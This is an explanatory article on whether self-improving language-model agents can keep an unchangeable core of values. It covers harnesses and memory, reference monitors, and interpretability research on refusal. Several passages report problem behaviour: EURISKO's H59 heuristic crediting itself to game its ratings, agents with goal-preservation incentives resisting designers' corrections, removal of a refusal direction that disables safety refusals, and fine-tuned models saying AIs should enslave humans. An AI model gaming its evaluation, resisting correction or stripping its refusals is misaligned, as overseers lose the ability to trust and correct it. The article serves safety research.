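# Immutable cores in self-improving AI agents whose values are learned

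## What a self-improving agent is made of, and what "immutable" can mean

A self-improving agent is an AI system whose own activity changes how it acts later. Most current designs are built around a language model, and they improve by rewriting the model's numerical parameters, its stored notes, its tools, its instructions, or the ordinary code that runs it. Designers usually want a few things to survive these changes, above all the agent's values. Values here are lasting dispositions that determine which outcomes and actions an agent favours or refuses, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. One proposal for protecting them is an immutable core, a part of the agent that none of its own changes may affect. The rest of the agent is the modifiable surface. Conventional software has had protected cores for decades. Researchers disagree about whether the idea carries over to an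 agent whose values were learned in training, and the disagreement is harder to resolve because "immutable" can mean at least three different things.

### Weights, context and harness

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation that depends on its weights, the numbers inside its neural network. A large model has many billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples or tasks, scoring the output, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After training, developers usually leave the weights alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses this as part of its test for what belongs to a model. It includes the weights, because they change while developers build the model and usually stay fixed after deployment, but excludes the prompt that a user types. A developer who wants different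 weights later can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that runs attached to them. Keeping the original weights fixed in this way is an example of freezing, which means preventing a chosen part of a system from changing while the rest continues to change.

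The model retains nothing between calls. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it a "stateless inference engine" in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Its context, the text it reads when it acts, has to contain whatever it needs for the task, including the request, the house rules and what happened five minutes ago. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from context to output. Once the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the context and some randomness in how the software picks each word.

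Another program, called the harness, therefore has to assemble the context and carry out any actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message for the user. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness at some point replaces the accumulated history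 with a shorter representation of it, from which the model continues.

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of a harness: a loop of this kind, an interface to tools, management of the context, and at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. On this definition a harness is engineering around the model and leaves the weights as they are. Around the harness, in turn, stand the evaluators that score the agent's work, the permissions that limit it, the stored earlier versions, and the operator's controls, such as an off switch. Harness and surroundings together make up the infrastructure.

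These agents keep their memory mostly in files. The glossary that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes for its coding agent Claude Code describes notes that the model writes for itself from a user's corrections. The harness stores these notes on disk and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index at the start of every session. A correction in one session can therefore change what the agent does in a later one without changing any weights. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes more generally that one model can behave very differently under different prompts, tools, memory and execution loops. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers also increasingly train frontier models with a specific harness in the loop, which makes the harness part of the agent's effective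 behaviour rather than a neutral wrapper.

### One update, step by step

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write a single step of self-improvement as

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Π is the whole agent before the step, and Π′ is the whole agent after it. τ is the trajectory, the record of what the agent observed and did on a task. r is the feedback, which may be a score or a written comment and may come from outside or from the agent's own evaluation. f is whatever procedure produces Π′ from Π, τ and r. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses an equation of the same form and names four components that f may change: the model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the order in which the agent goes through its steps. An update may change only one of these.

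This version of Shao and colleagues' customer-service example includes some invented details. A customer complains that a parcel came late. The harness places the message in the context along with the shop's rules, the model requests the refund tool, the harness issues the refund, and the customer leaves five stars. The exchange is τ and the five stars are r. In this agent, f is a routine that asks the model for a lesson and appends the answer to a memory file. Here the lesson is that customers who get refunds leave top ratings. The model's weights, the tools and the workflow do not change. The next day, another customer asks only where a parcel is. The harness retrieves the note and puts it in the context, and the model offers a refund. If this customer also leaves five stars, f adds another note in favor of refunds.

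*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides f into proposal, selection and commitment. The shop's routine might propose several notes, select one by estimating its usefulness and checking whether the change is authorised, and then commit it to the file, or commit nothing. Chen and colleagues insist that evidence of a change's usefulness does not give permission to reuse it more widely. The refund note illustrates this, since it did predict good ratings.

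In this notation, an agent with an immutable core is a pair Π = (K, S), where K is the core, S is the modifiable surface, and K′ = K at every step, whatever τ and r were. The proposals can be anything, provided the commitment step never writes to K. This requirement constrains what f writes and has no term for what the agent does afterwards.

Gao and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if it persists and alters the agent's policy, meaning how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that storing information is not enough, because a note in a file does not change the agent if nothing ever retrieves it.

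The four components in the equation differ in ways that matter here. *SIA* (2026), which compares harness changes and weight updates in one agent, describes the harness as shaping how the agent searches and weight updates as changing what the model knows. Tallam (2026) draws a distinction in *Layered Mutability* that matters more for a protected core. Editing the agent's written self-description changes the instruction, while editing the weights changes the model that interprets it. A locked text can therefore stay the same word for word while the model that interprets it changes. Agents already make both kinds of edit. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) rewrites weights directly, with no training step, and some of the agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) revise their own written values while a set of invariants stays fixed.

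### A goal in a variable and a goal in a network

Theorists of artificial agents used to assume that an agent's goal would be an explicit object, usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world so that the agent can pick the action leading to the highest one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats this function as part of the agent's definition, which must be present from the first time step. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the programmers specify it over the states in the agent's model of the world. The goal of such an agent is a distinct part that an engineer can locate. A refund program in the same style might contain the line `max_refund = 20` and a later line that compares every payment with that number. An engineer who wants the limit to hold makes both lines read-only.

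A language-model agent has no such line for the goals its model acquired in training. The code that runs the network performs the same few operations, such as multiplication and addition, whether the model refuses a request or complies. The difference lies in the weights, which training adjusted together until the outputs scored well. Nobody wrote any of them to mean "do not pay out without a reason". The resulting dispositions may still sit in some identifiable part of the network, but that has to be tested, because the architecture does not settle it.

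The agent's instructions state goals in plain words, in a file that anyone can lock, but that file is part of the context. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and may follow either of two contradictory instructions. The harness enforces permission settings regardless of what the model outputs. Similarly, the line `max_refund = 20` limits payments because another line of code determines how the program uses the number, whereas the sentence "never refund more than 20 euros" limits payments only to the extent that training has produced a model that follows such sentences. Locking the file prevents changes to the sentence but does not make the model more likely to follow it.

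### Three things "immutable" can mean

In the plainest sense, a component is immutable if the file that holds it stays bit-for-bit identical after deployment. An engineer can confirm this with a checksum, a short number computed from the file that any accidental alteration would almost certainly change.

In a second sense, the component is immutable if its input-output function, F, stays the same. This means that F returns the same output as before for every possible input, or the same probabilities where the output is partly random. Either the bits or the function can change without the other changing. An engineer can renumber the units inside a layer of a network and rearrange the weights to match, which changes the file but not the function. The same file can also yield a different function if the software that reads it changes, or if an adapter is added to run alongside the network.

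How much this matters depends on where one draws the boundary of the component. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) writes a model's output as f(x; θ, φ), where x is the input, θ a frozen set of core parameters and φ a separate set that adapts the model's behaviour. It defines the model's identity as the behaviour that θ produces without the adaptive parts. The definition is consistent and useful for undoing an adaptation, since one can remove φ. But users interact with the model while φ is attached, and under this definition no change to φ could alter the model's identity, even one that turned every refusal into compliance.

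The remaining sense, and the one that people worried about an agent's values presumably have in mind, concerns conduct: faced with the same situation, the agent does the same thing. A situation is something out in the world, such as a customer asking about a parcel. The model never receives the situation itself. It receives a context that the harness builds from the situation and the memory. With s for the situation, m for the memory at the time, and H for the harness's way of combining them,

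conduct in situation s = F(H(s, m))

F and H can both stay exactly as they were, and the result can still change, because m does.

A frozen component can behave differently as its memory changes, as an example small enough to check by hand shows. Suppose the component counts the notes in its context that report a top rating after a refund, and those that report one after a plain answer. If the first count is larger, it offers a refund. Otherwise it answers the question. On the first day the memory is empty, so a customer who asks about a parcel gets an answer. A month later the memory holds nine notes of the refund kind and four of the other, and the same customer asks the same question and gets a refund. The checksum still matches, and the function is unchanged, as one can verify by emptying the memory and asking again. A real language model does something far more complicated than counting,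 and a good one might well disregard those notes, but a matching checksum would not show whether it does.

Immutable conduct, unlike immutable bits, has to be qualified, because an agent whose conduct stayed the same in every respect would not be improving. Anyone who asks for it has to list which conduct must not change, such as issuing no unrequested refunds, giving no help with certain kinds of harm, or not resisting being switched off. They can then check that conduct only by testing the agent in a finite number of situations and hoping that they are representative. An agent might pass such a test even after retraining had changed every one of its weights. Unchanged bits are therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for unchanged conduct, but one can check them completely.

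People disagree about which part of an agent could serve as an immutable core. Some hold that only infrastructure can usefully be frozen, because evaluators, permissions and off switches are ordinary code with clear boundaries, whereas values are spread across weights and context without such boundaries. Two recent designs rely on protecting infrastructure. In *Exo* (2026), a guardian outside the agent's editable code decides whether a rewritten version goes live. In *Ouroboros* (2026), the agent may rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile, but not a set of principles or the operator's powers to shut it down, roll it back or replace it. Others hold that a designer can isolate a value or steering component by reserving some of the parameters for it or building it as a separate module. The split between θ and φ is one attempt at a fixed core inside the network. *Model Medicine* (2026)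 proposes another, a layered core whose parts differ in how readily they change, and says that validating it would require building and testing such architectures. Much depends on whether what an agent favours can be separated from what it knows. Recognising a harmful request takes a good deal of knowledge about the world, and if values and knowledge depend on the same weights, a designer cannot protect the values from change without also freezing some of the learning.

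## How a protected core works in conventional software

Around 1970, the designers of shared computers had to protect a core from other programs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time and run their own programs on it. Such a program might try to read a secret file, or alter the operating system so that nothing would stop it from reading one. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel of specialists recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference, meaning every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the idea to earlier work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others.

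### One request, step by step

A reference monitor needs a record of who may do what. Anderson draws this record as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user, or a program running for a user) and a column for each object (a file, a device, a program). Each cell lists the operations the subject may perform on the object. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, distinguishes this specification from the monitor that enforces it.

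Suppose the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds keeps its lessons in a file called `notes`. The line `max_refund = 20` is in another file, `limits`, which the payment code reads before every payment. The matrix might look like this:

| Subject | `notes` | `limits` | the matrix itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent | read, write | read | nothing |
| operator | read, write | read, write | read, write |

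Large refunds have brought in good ratings, and the agent's update routine now proposes to raise the limit to 500.

1. The routine cannot write to the disk directly. It makes a system call, a request to the operating system that names an operation ("write") and an object (`limits`).
2. The processor suspends the agent's program and runs the monitor.
3. The monitor looks up which subject the program is running for. It takes this from the operating system's own records and ignores anything the program supplies about itself.
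4. The monitor reads the cell for the agent and `limits`, which contains only "read".
5. Since "write" is missing, the monitor returns an error and the file stays as it was. The same request for `notes` would have gone through.

This is how a designer can get K′ = K at every step. The check doesn't depend on whether a limit of 500 is a good idea. The core is immutable only to subjects whose rows don't permit them to change it, so the operator can still change the limit. Anderson expects permissions to change often, and includes the programs that edit them in the protected part of the system.

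The agent might also ask another program to make the change, such as a backup service that is allowed to overwrite any file. Operating systems of the period were vulnerable to this because a service usually could not identify its caller. Anderson therefore requires that a program working on a user's behalf have only that user's permissions. When the backup service works for the agent, it can overwrite `notes` but not `limits`.

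### The four conditions

A core of this kind gives reliable protection only if it meets four conditions:

1. Tamper-proof: nothing that the core restrains can change the core.
2. Always invoked: every action that the core is supposed to govern passes through it.
3. Verifiable: the core is small enough for people to check completely that it works.
4. Stable inputs: the information that reaches the core keeps the meaning it had when the designers wrote the core.

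According to Anderson's study, the monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked and verifiable. The matrix must be tamper-proof as well as the monitor's code, because an agent that could edit its own row could give itself permission to write to `limits`. Since the monitor must always be invoked, even trusted programs can't skip its check. Anderson argues that if designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and verifiable too.

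The core's size is limited so that all of it can be checked, because testing cannot replace a complete check. Groups of specialists known as tiger teams had tried to break into commercial systems, and every known attempt had succeeded, revealing a flaw. But Anderson points out that a failed attempt would not have shown whether the system was secure.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The supervisor did not qualify as a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had broken into it. Anderson thought designers had to build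 security in from the start and collect the security-relevant code in one place, because they could not repair such a system by adding controls afterwards.

Anderson's study assumes that the system has identified every user correctly, that the lines between users and machine are secure, and that the hardware works. Together, these come close to assuming stable inputs, which are not among Anderson's requirements. If a stranger types in the operator's password, the monitor will work correctly but give the stranger the operator's permissions.

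The refund limit could fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop starts selling in Kuwait, and a programmer changes the order system to pass on amounts in the customer's own currency. A Kuwaiti dinar is worth roughly three euros. The payment code still compares each amount with 20, so it now allows refunds of up to about 60 euros. This happens even though nobody has changed the limit, the code applies it to every payment, and the comparison is simple enough for anyone to verify.

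In conventional software, the terms a protected core relies on usually keep their meaning without anyone having to think about it. Code outside the core defines what an account number, a file name or the word "write" refers to, and that code stays the same until a programmer edits it. A self-improving agent may edit that code itself, or may feed the core signals from a network that is still learning.

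### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the self-modifying program EURISKO in 1976. It searched for new concepts in fields such as number theory and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) compares the process to evolution, since the program modified and combined ideas and the ones that rated well survived. In 1981 EURISKO won a national tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet it designed under Lenat's supervision.

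Lenat (1983) describes EURISKO, a program that stored every concept and heuristic as a record with named slots. The `Worth` slot held a rating between 0 and 1000, and `MyCreator` named the person or heuristic that had produced the record. The program could change almost all of this. Heuristics could modify other heuristics, and the main control loop was a set of records that the program could rewrite, though Lenat reports that such rewrites always produced bugs. Even the program's quick response to a user's interruption came from modifiable rules.

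H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, soon had a rating of 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what made it so valuable. They eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so received credit for work it had not contributed to.

EURISKO, a self-modifying program, had exploited its own evaluation, and Lenat's group found this hard to prevent. The program's heuristics had full access to its code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard written into it. The group eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, which is a protected core in the conventional sense.

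Lenat describes the remedy in a single sentence and does not list what the protected code contained. The omission matters because H59 had falsified the record of discoveries without altering the rule that turned them into ratings. Locking only the rule would presumably have left H59's rating at 999. An effective core would also have had to control what could write to the list of discoverers, so that it named only heuristics that had discovered something.

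Lenat's other example of a strange bug resolved itself without a safeguard. During an experiment that Lenat calls ill-advised, EURISKO produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as bad and marked them for deletion. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and the program happened to delete it among the first. Lenat also reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time and removed heuristics that looked wrong. EURISKO's stability therefore depended partly on luck and largely on human intervention.

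In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that immutable parts can restrain a self-modifying system at or above human level, because its adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. Such a system might also ask or bribe people to change the parts it cannot change itself. Goertzel presents this as a strong feeling and does not test it. H59 makes the worry about workarounds more concrete, since a very simple heuristic could have defeated a locked rating rule. But that workaround depended on unstable inputs, and others depend on actions that never pass through the core. A core that met all four conditions would prevent both kinds of workaround, but it would not stop an agent from persuading the operator to use their permission to change the limit.

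### Agents that judge their own changes

Some theorists have asked whether a rational agent would need a lock to prevent it from changing its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same goal. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason not to change its goal, and Omohundro concludes that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals.

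Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues use as an example, puts a related idea into a program. At each step the machine may rewrite any part of its own source code, but only if it has proved that the rewrite benefits its expected future utility. Write p for the present program, p′ for the proposed one and u for the utility function in force at that moment. The machine then needs a proof that

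E[u | p′] > E[u | p]

where E[u | p] is the utility it can expect if p keeps running. The function u is part of the code, and no lock protects it. Any replacement, however, has to win by the standard of the function it would replace. A faster version of the same program can pass this test. A new goal would usually fail it, because a machine with a different goal would do things that score worse on the old one.

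Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it works only for agents that evaluate their options in a particular way. In their model, an agent at step t chooses an action in the world together with the utility function that it will have from the next step on. (In a more general version, it chooses its next policy.) A utility function scores each possible history between 0 and 1. A safe agent ranks an option a by

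Q(a) = E_real[ u_t(h_t) + γ u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ² u_t(h_{t+2}) + … ]

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to and including step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. E_real is an average over futures in which the agent, after any change to itself, behaves as the changed agent would. So the agent has to foresee how a modification would affect its behavior. It also has to score every future step with u_t, its current utility function, even steps at which it would be using a different one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent does both.

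Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. It can keep its goal or switch, and some invented numbers show how the choice comes out. Let each step be a whole game, with a score of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. An agent that tries to win succeeds in 80% of its games. One that scores 1 regardless has no reason to look for good moves, and wins 10%. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10. Counting from the first game after the choice, the options have these values:

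| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: foresees the change, uses the current goal | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | keeps |
| Ignorant: assumes it will play as before, uses the current goal | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | either |
| Hedonistic: uses whatever goal is then in force | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | switches |

Everitt and colleagues named the hedonistic and ignorant agents. The hedonistic agent switches to a new utility function because that function will give it the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent between switching and keeping its current function, and may damage itself by accident.

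The proof that realistic agents are safe works by induction. Suppose the agent acts optimally by its original utility function. If a successor would act worse by that function in some situation that could arise, choosing it would give a lower Q than keeping the present policy, so the agent does not choose it. Any successor it does choose therefore also acts optimally by the original function, and the same argument applies at the next step. The designer does not have to forbid or penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make changes that are no worse by the original function. The "only if" half has weaker support, because the theorems show that ignorant and hedonistic agents can go wrong but do not cover every possible way to evaluate a modification.

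Even a realistic agent might tamper with its inputs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it could reprogram the chessboard to report high rewards for games it has not won. Its utility function would stay the same, but the reports it evaluates would become meaningless, much as EURISKO's list of discoverers did.

Goal preservation can also work against the designers. If they specified the original utility function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve through learning, as some researchers think it must, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. An access matrix does not have this problem in itself, since it gives the operator a separate row of permissions.

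The result also depends on perfect optimisation, which no real agent achieves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose plan at the start may fall short of the best one by a small amount ε. Because the agent discounts the future, a loss of size δ at step t counts at the start as only γ^(t−1) × δ. A plan that includes a disastrous self-modification far in the future can therefore still look nearly optimal. In the worst case, the expected loss from step t onwards is about

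min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything there is to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound starts at a thousandth of the total and reaches all of it by step 67. Mistaken knowledge does not build up in the same way. If the agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, however long it runs.

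These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not suggest that every such agent would decline this far. The decline also would not matter to someone who discounted the future as steeply as the agent does. But designers usually care how an agent will behave later, and its interest in keeping its goal does not guarantee that it will keep it. This is a reason to want a lock as well, provided that there is something to lock.

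### A goal with an address and a boundary

All these schemes assume a goal that an engineer can locate. The access matrix has a column for `limits` because the refund limit is in a file with that name. EURISKO's ratings had their own slots. The Gödel machine's utility function is part of its source code. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model has a utility function, a belief about how the world responds to its actions, and a policy, and it can replace the utility function without altering the belief.

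That separation comes from the definition of the agent, and an observer could not infer it from the agent's behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues note that, at least where an agent cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes. An observer can therefore always attribute a goal to an agent, including one that runs on a neural network. But protecting that goal would mean protecting everything the agent does, including its mistakes. A useful core needs a narrower boundary, one that separates what the agent favours from everything else that determines how it acts.

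The boundary between an agent and its environment can also be unclear. Tětek and colleagues treat self-modification as a special kind of action, separate from actions in the world, but they note that if an agent is embedded in its environment without a clear boundary, it may be impossible to define what counts as self-modification. The shop's agent is already close to this situation, since it writes notes to a file and later reads them back as context. An engineer can decide whether that file counts as part of the agent, but can't separate out learned values in the same way because they aren't stored in a file of their own.

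## How far values can be located in a network's weights

Training may put an agent's values in one part of the network, where an engineer could find and lock them. Researchers have looked for such a part mainly by studying how models refuse harmful requests, because refusals are easy to provoke and count. Their results seem to conflict, because some researchers can switch refusal on and off by changing one pattern in a network's activity, while others have searched the weights for a part that holds only safe behaviour and have not found one.

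A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute something from the list and adds the result to it. The final list determines the next token. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list has 5,120 numbers and the stack has 48 layers. The numbers in the list are the model's activity, and they change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A direction is a fixed pattern across the 5,120 numbers, and a list can contain more or less of it.

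### Three tests of location

One test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's activity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on six chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, after which the models refused almost nothing. The old probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 75% of the time, and in some cases more than 99%. Probes separated the same requests almost as well in three models that had never had safety training, so safety training wasn't the source of the information. A successful probe therefore shows that the activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it to decide anything.

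A more demanding test is to remove part of the network, such as a layer or a direction, and see whether a behaviour such as refusal changes. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on that part. But removing a large enough part of any network will stop refusals along with everything else, so the experimenter has to check that the model can still do other things, and that removing a random part of the same size doesn't stop refusals. Adding the part where it was absent can show that it is enough to produce the behaviour.

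Experimenters can also copy internal states from one model into another. Lee and colleagues ran each damaged model alongside its original on the same text, and overwrote the damaged model's activity at one layer with the original's. This had little effect at low layers, but refusals returned when the overwritten layer was about halfway through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or higher. The layers above that depth had also gone through the harmful training, but evidently could still produce a refusal when given the right input. The test shows the depth by which the network has computed the information needed for a refusal, but not which weights computed it, since they could be anywhere below that depth.

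### One direction for refusal

The best-known removal experiment is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. To find such a direction, an experimenter runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, averages the activity over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction r. For activity x at some point in the network, the two interventions are

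removal: x′ = x − (x · r) r

addition: x′ = x + α r

where x · r is the amount of r in x, and α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. If the list had only two numbers, with x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), removal would give (0, 4). Removing r throughout the network stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety training, can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

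Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of vague or impossible requests. How many directions it takes to control refusal remains unclear, according to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), though even a few dozen would be a small share of the thousands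 available.

Something similar holds for a model's character as a whole. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, averaged the activity for each role, and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant character lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity away from that end, the models more readily took on new identities, and one said it had been born in São Paulo. In two of the models, they also kept activity along this direction from falling below the level typical of the assistant. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

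The axis measures resemblance to the assistant, which is only loosely related to good conduct. Prompting a model to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from the assistant, but it gave more harmful replies as the demon. The axis also seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues found much the same pattern in models that had only learned to predict text, where it favoured helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants.

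### A search for safety in the weights

These interventions all act on activity, which the network computes afresh for every input, but an engineer can freeze only the weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate place for safety in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, which have about 1 to 7 billion weights each.

Let W₀ denote a model's weights before its developers trained it to be helpful and harmless, and W_A the weights afterwards. The difference Δ = W_A − W₀ is the total change this training made. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, ranks directions in the space of weights by how much of Δ lies along them. The top k directions form a candidate safety subspace, and a projection P_k keeps only the part of a later update that falls inside it. If the subspace held safety and little else, harmful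 fine-tuning should change the weights mainly within it, while training in mathematics should not.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, then kept only part of the resulting update. They measured skill by accuracy on a mathematics test, and had another model rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. The results for Qwen-2.5 3B were typical:

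| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61% | 1.47 |
| half of the directions, from a random matrix | 64% | 1.57 |
| half of the directions, the top ones in Δ | 65% | 1.69 |
| all | 73% | 1.99 |

Keeping only the part of an update that lay along the top directions preserved more of the harm than keeping the part along random directions, and slightly more of the mathematical skill. Deleting the part inside the subspace lowered both harmfulness and skill, and lowered skill faster than random deletions did. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from mathematics training than with a reversal of Δ, although reversing Δ also makes a model less safe. They again found no separate subspace in models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. They interpret the top directions as those along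 which any training changes behaviour most.

The study covers only linear subspaces in fairly small models, so a safety-specific set of weights could still exist in some other shape, and other researchers have looked for individual weights that refusal depends on. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate region for harmful prompts in the models' activity. This finding is compatible with the refusal direction, which is a difference between average activities, because they compared the main directions of activity for each set of prompts. Two sets can share nearly all of these directions and still have different averages.

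### Emergent misalignment

If values and other learning share weights, training on a narrow task could alter unrelated values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered without comment with code that contained a security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, and the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, and Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% for GPT-4o on a broader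 set of 48.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code with the user asking for it, say for a security class. Since the insecure code was identical, they suspect that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. The effect may be less robust than these results suggest. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of that improvement depended on the length of the answers.

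Much of the research on the cause of emergent misalignment points to the model's character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activity before and after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding one of these, which they named "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the retrained models. Models without safety training also became misaligned after training on bad advice.

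Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such features in four open models and matched them to stories about villains and domination in pre-training text. This suggests that the narrow training strengthens a character the model had already learned from human writing. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activity before the narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

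In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content, in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When the model was trained on mildly wrong mathematics solutions, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The share rose to over 60% when the solutions were nonsensical. They attribute the increase to a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

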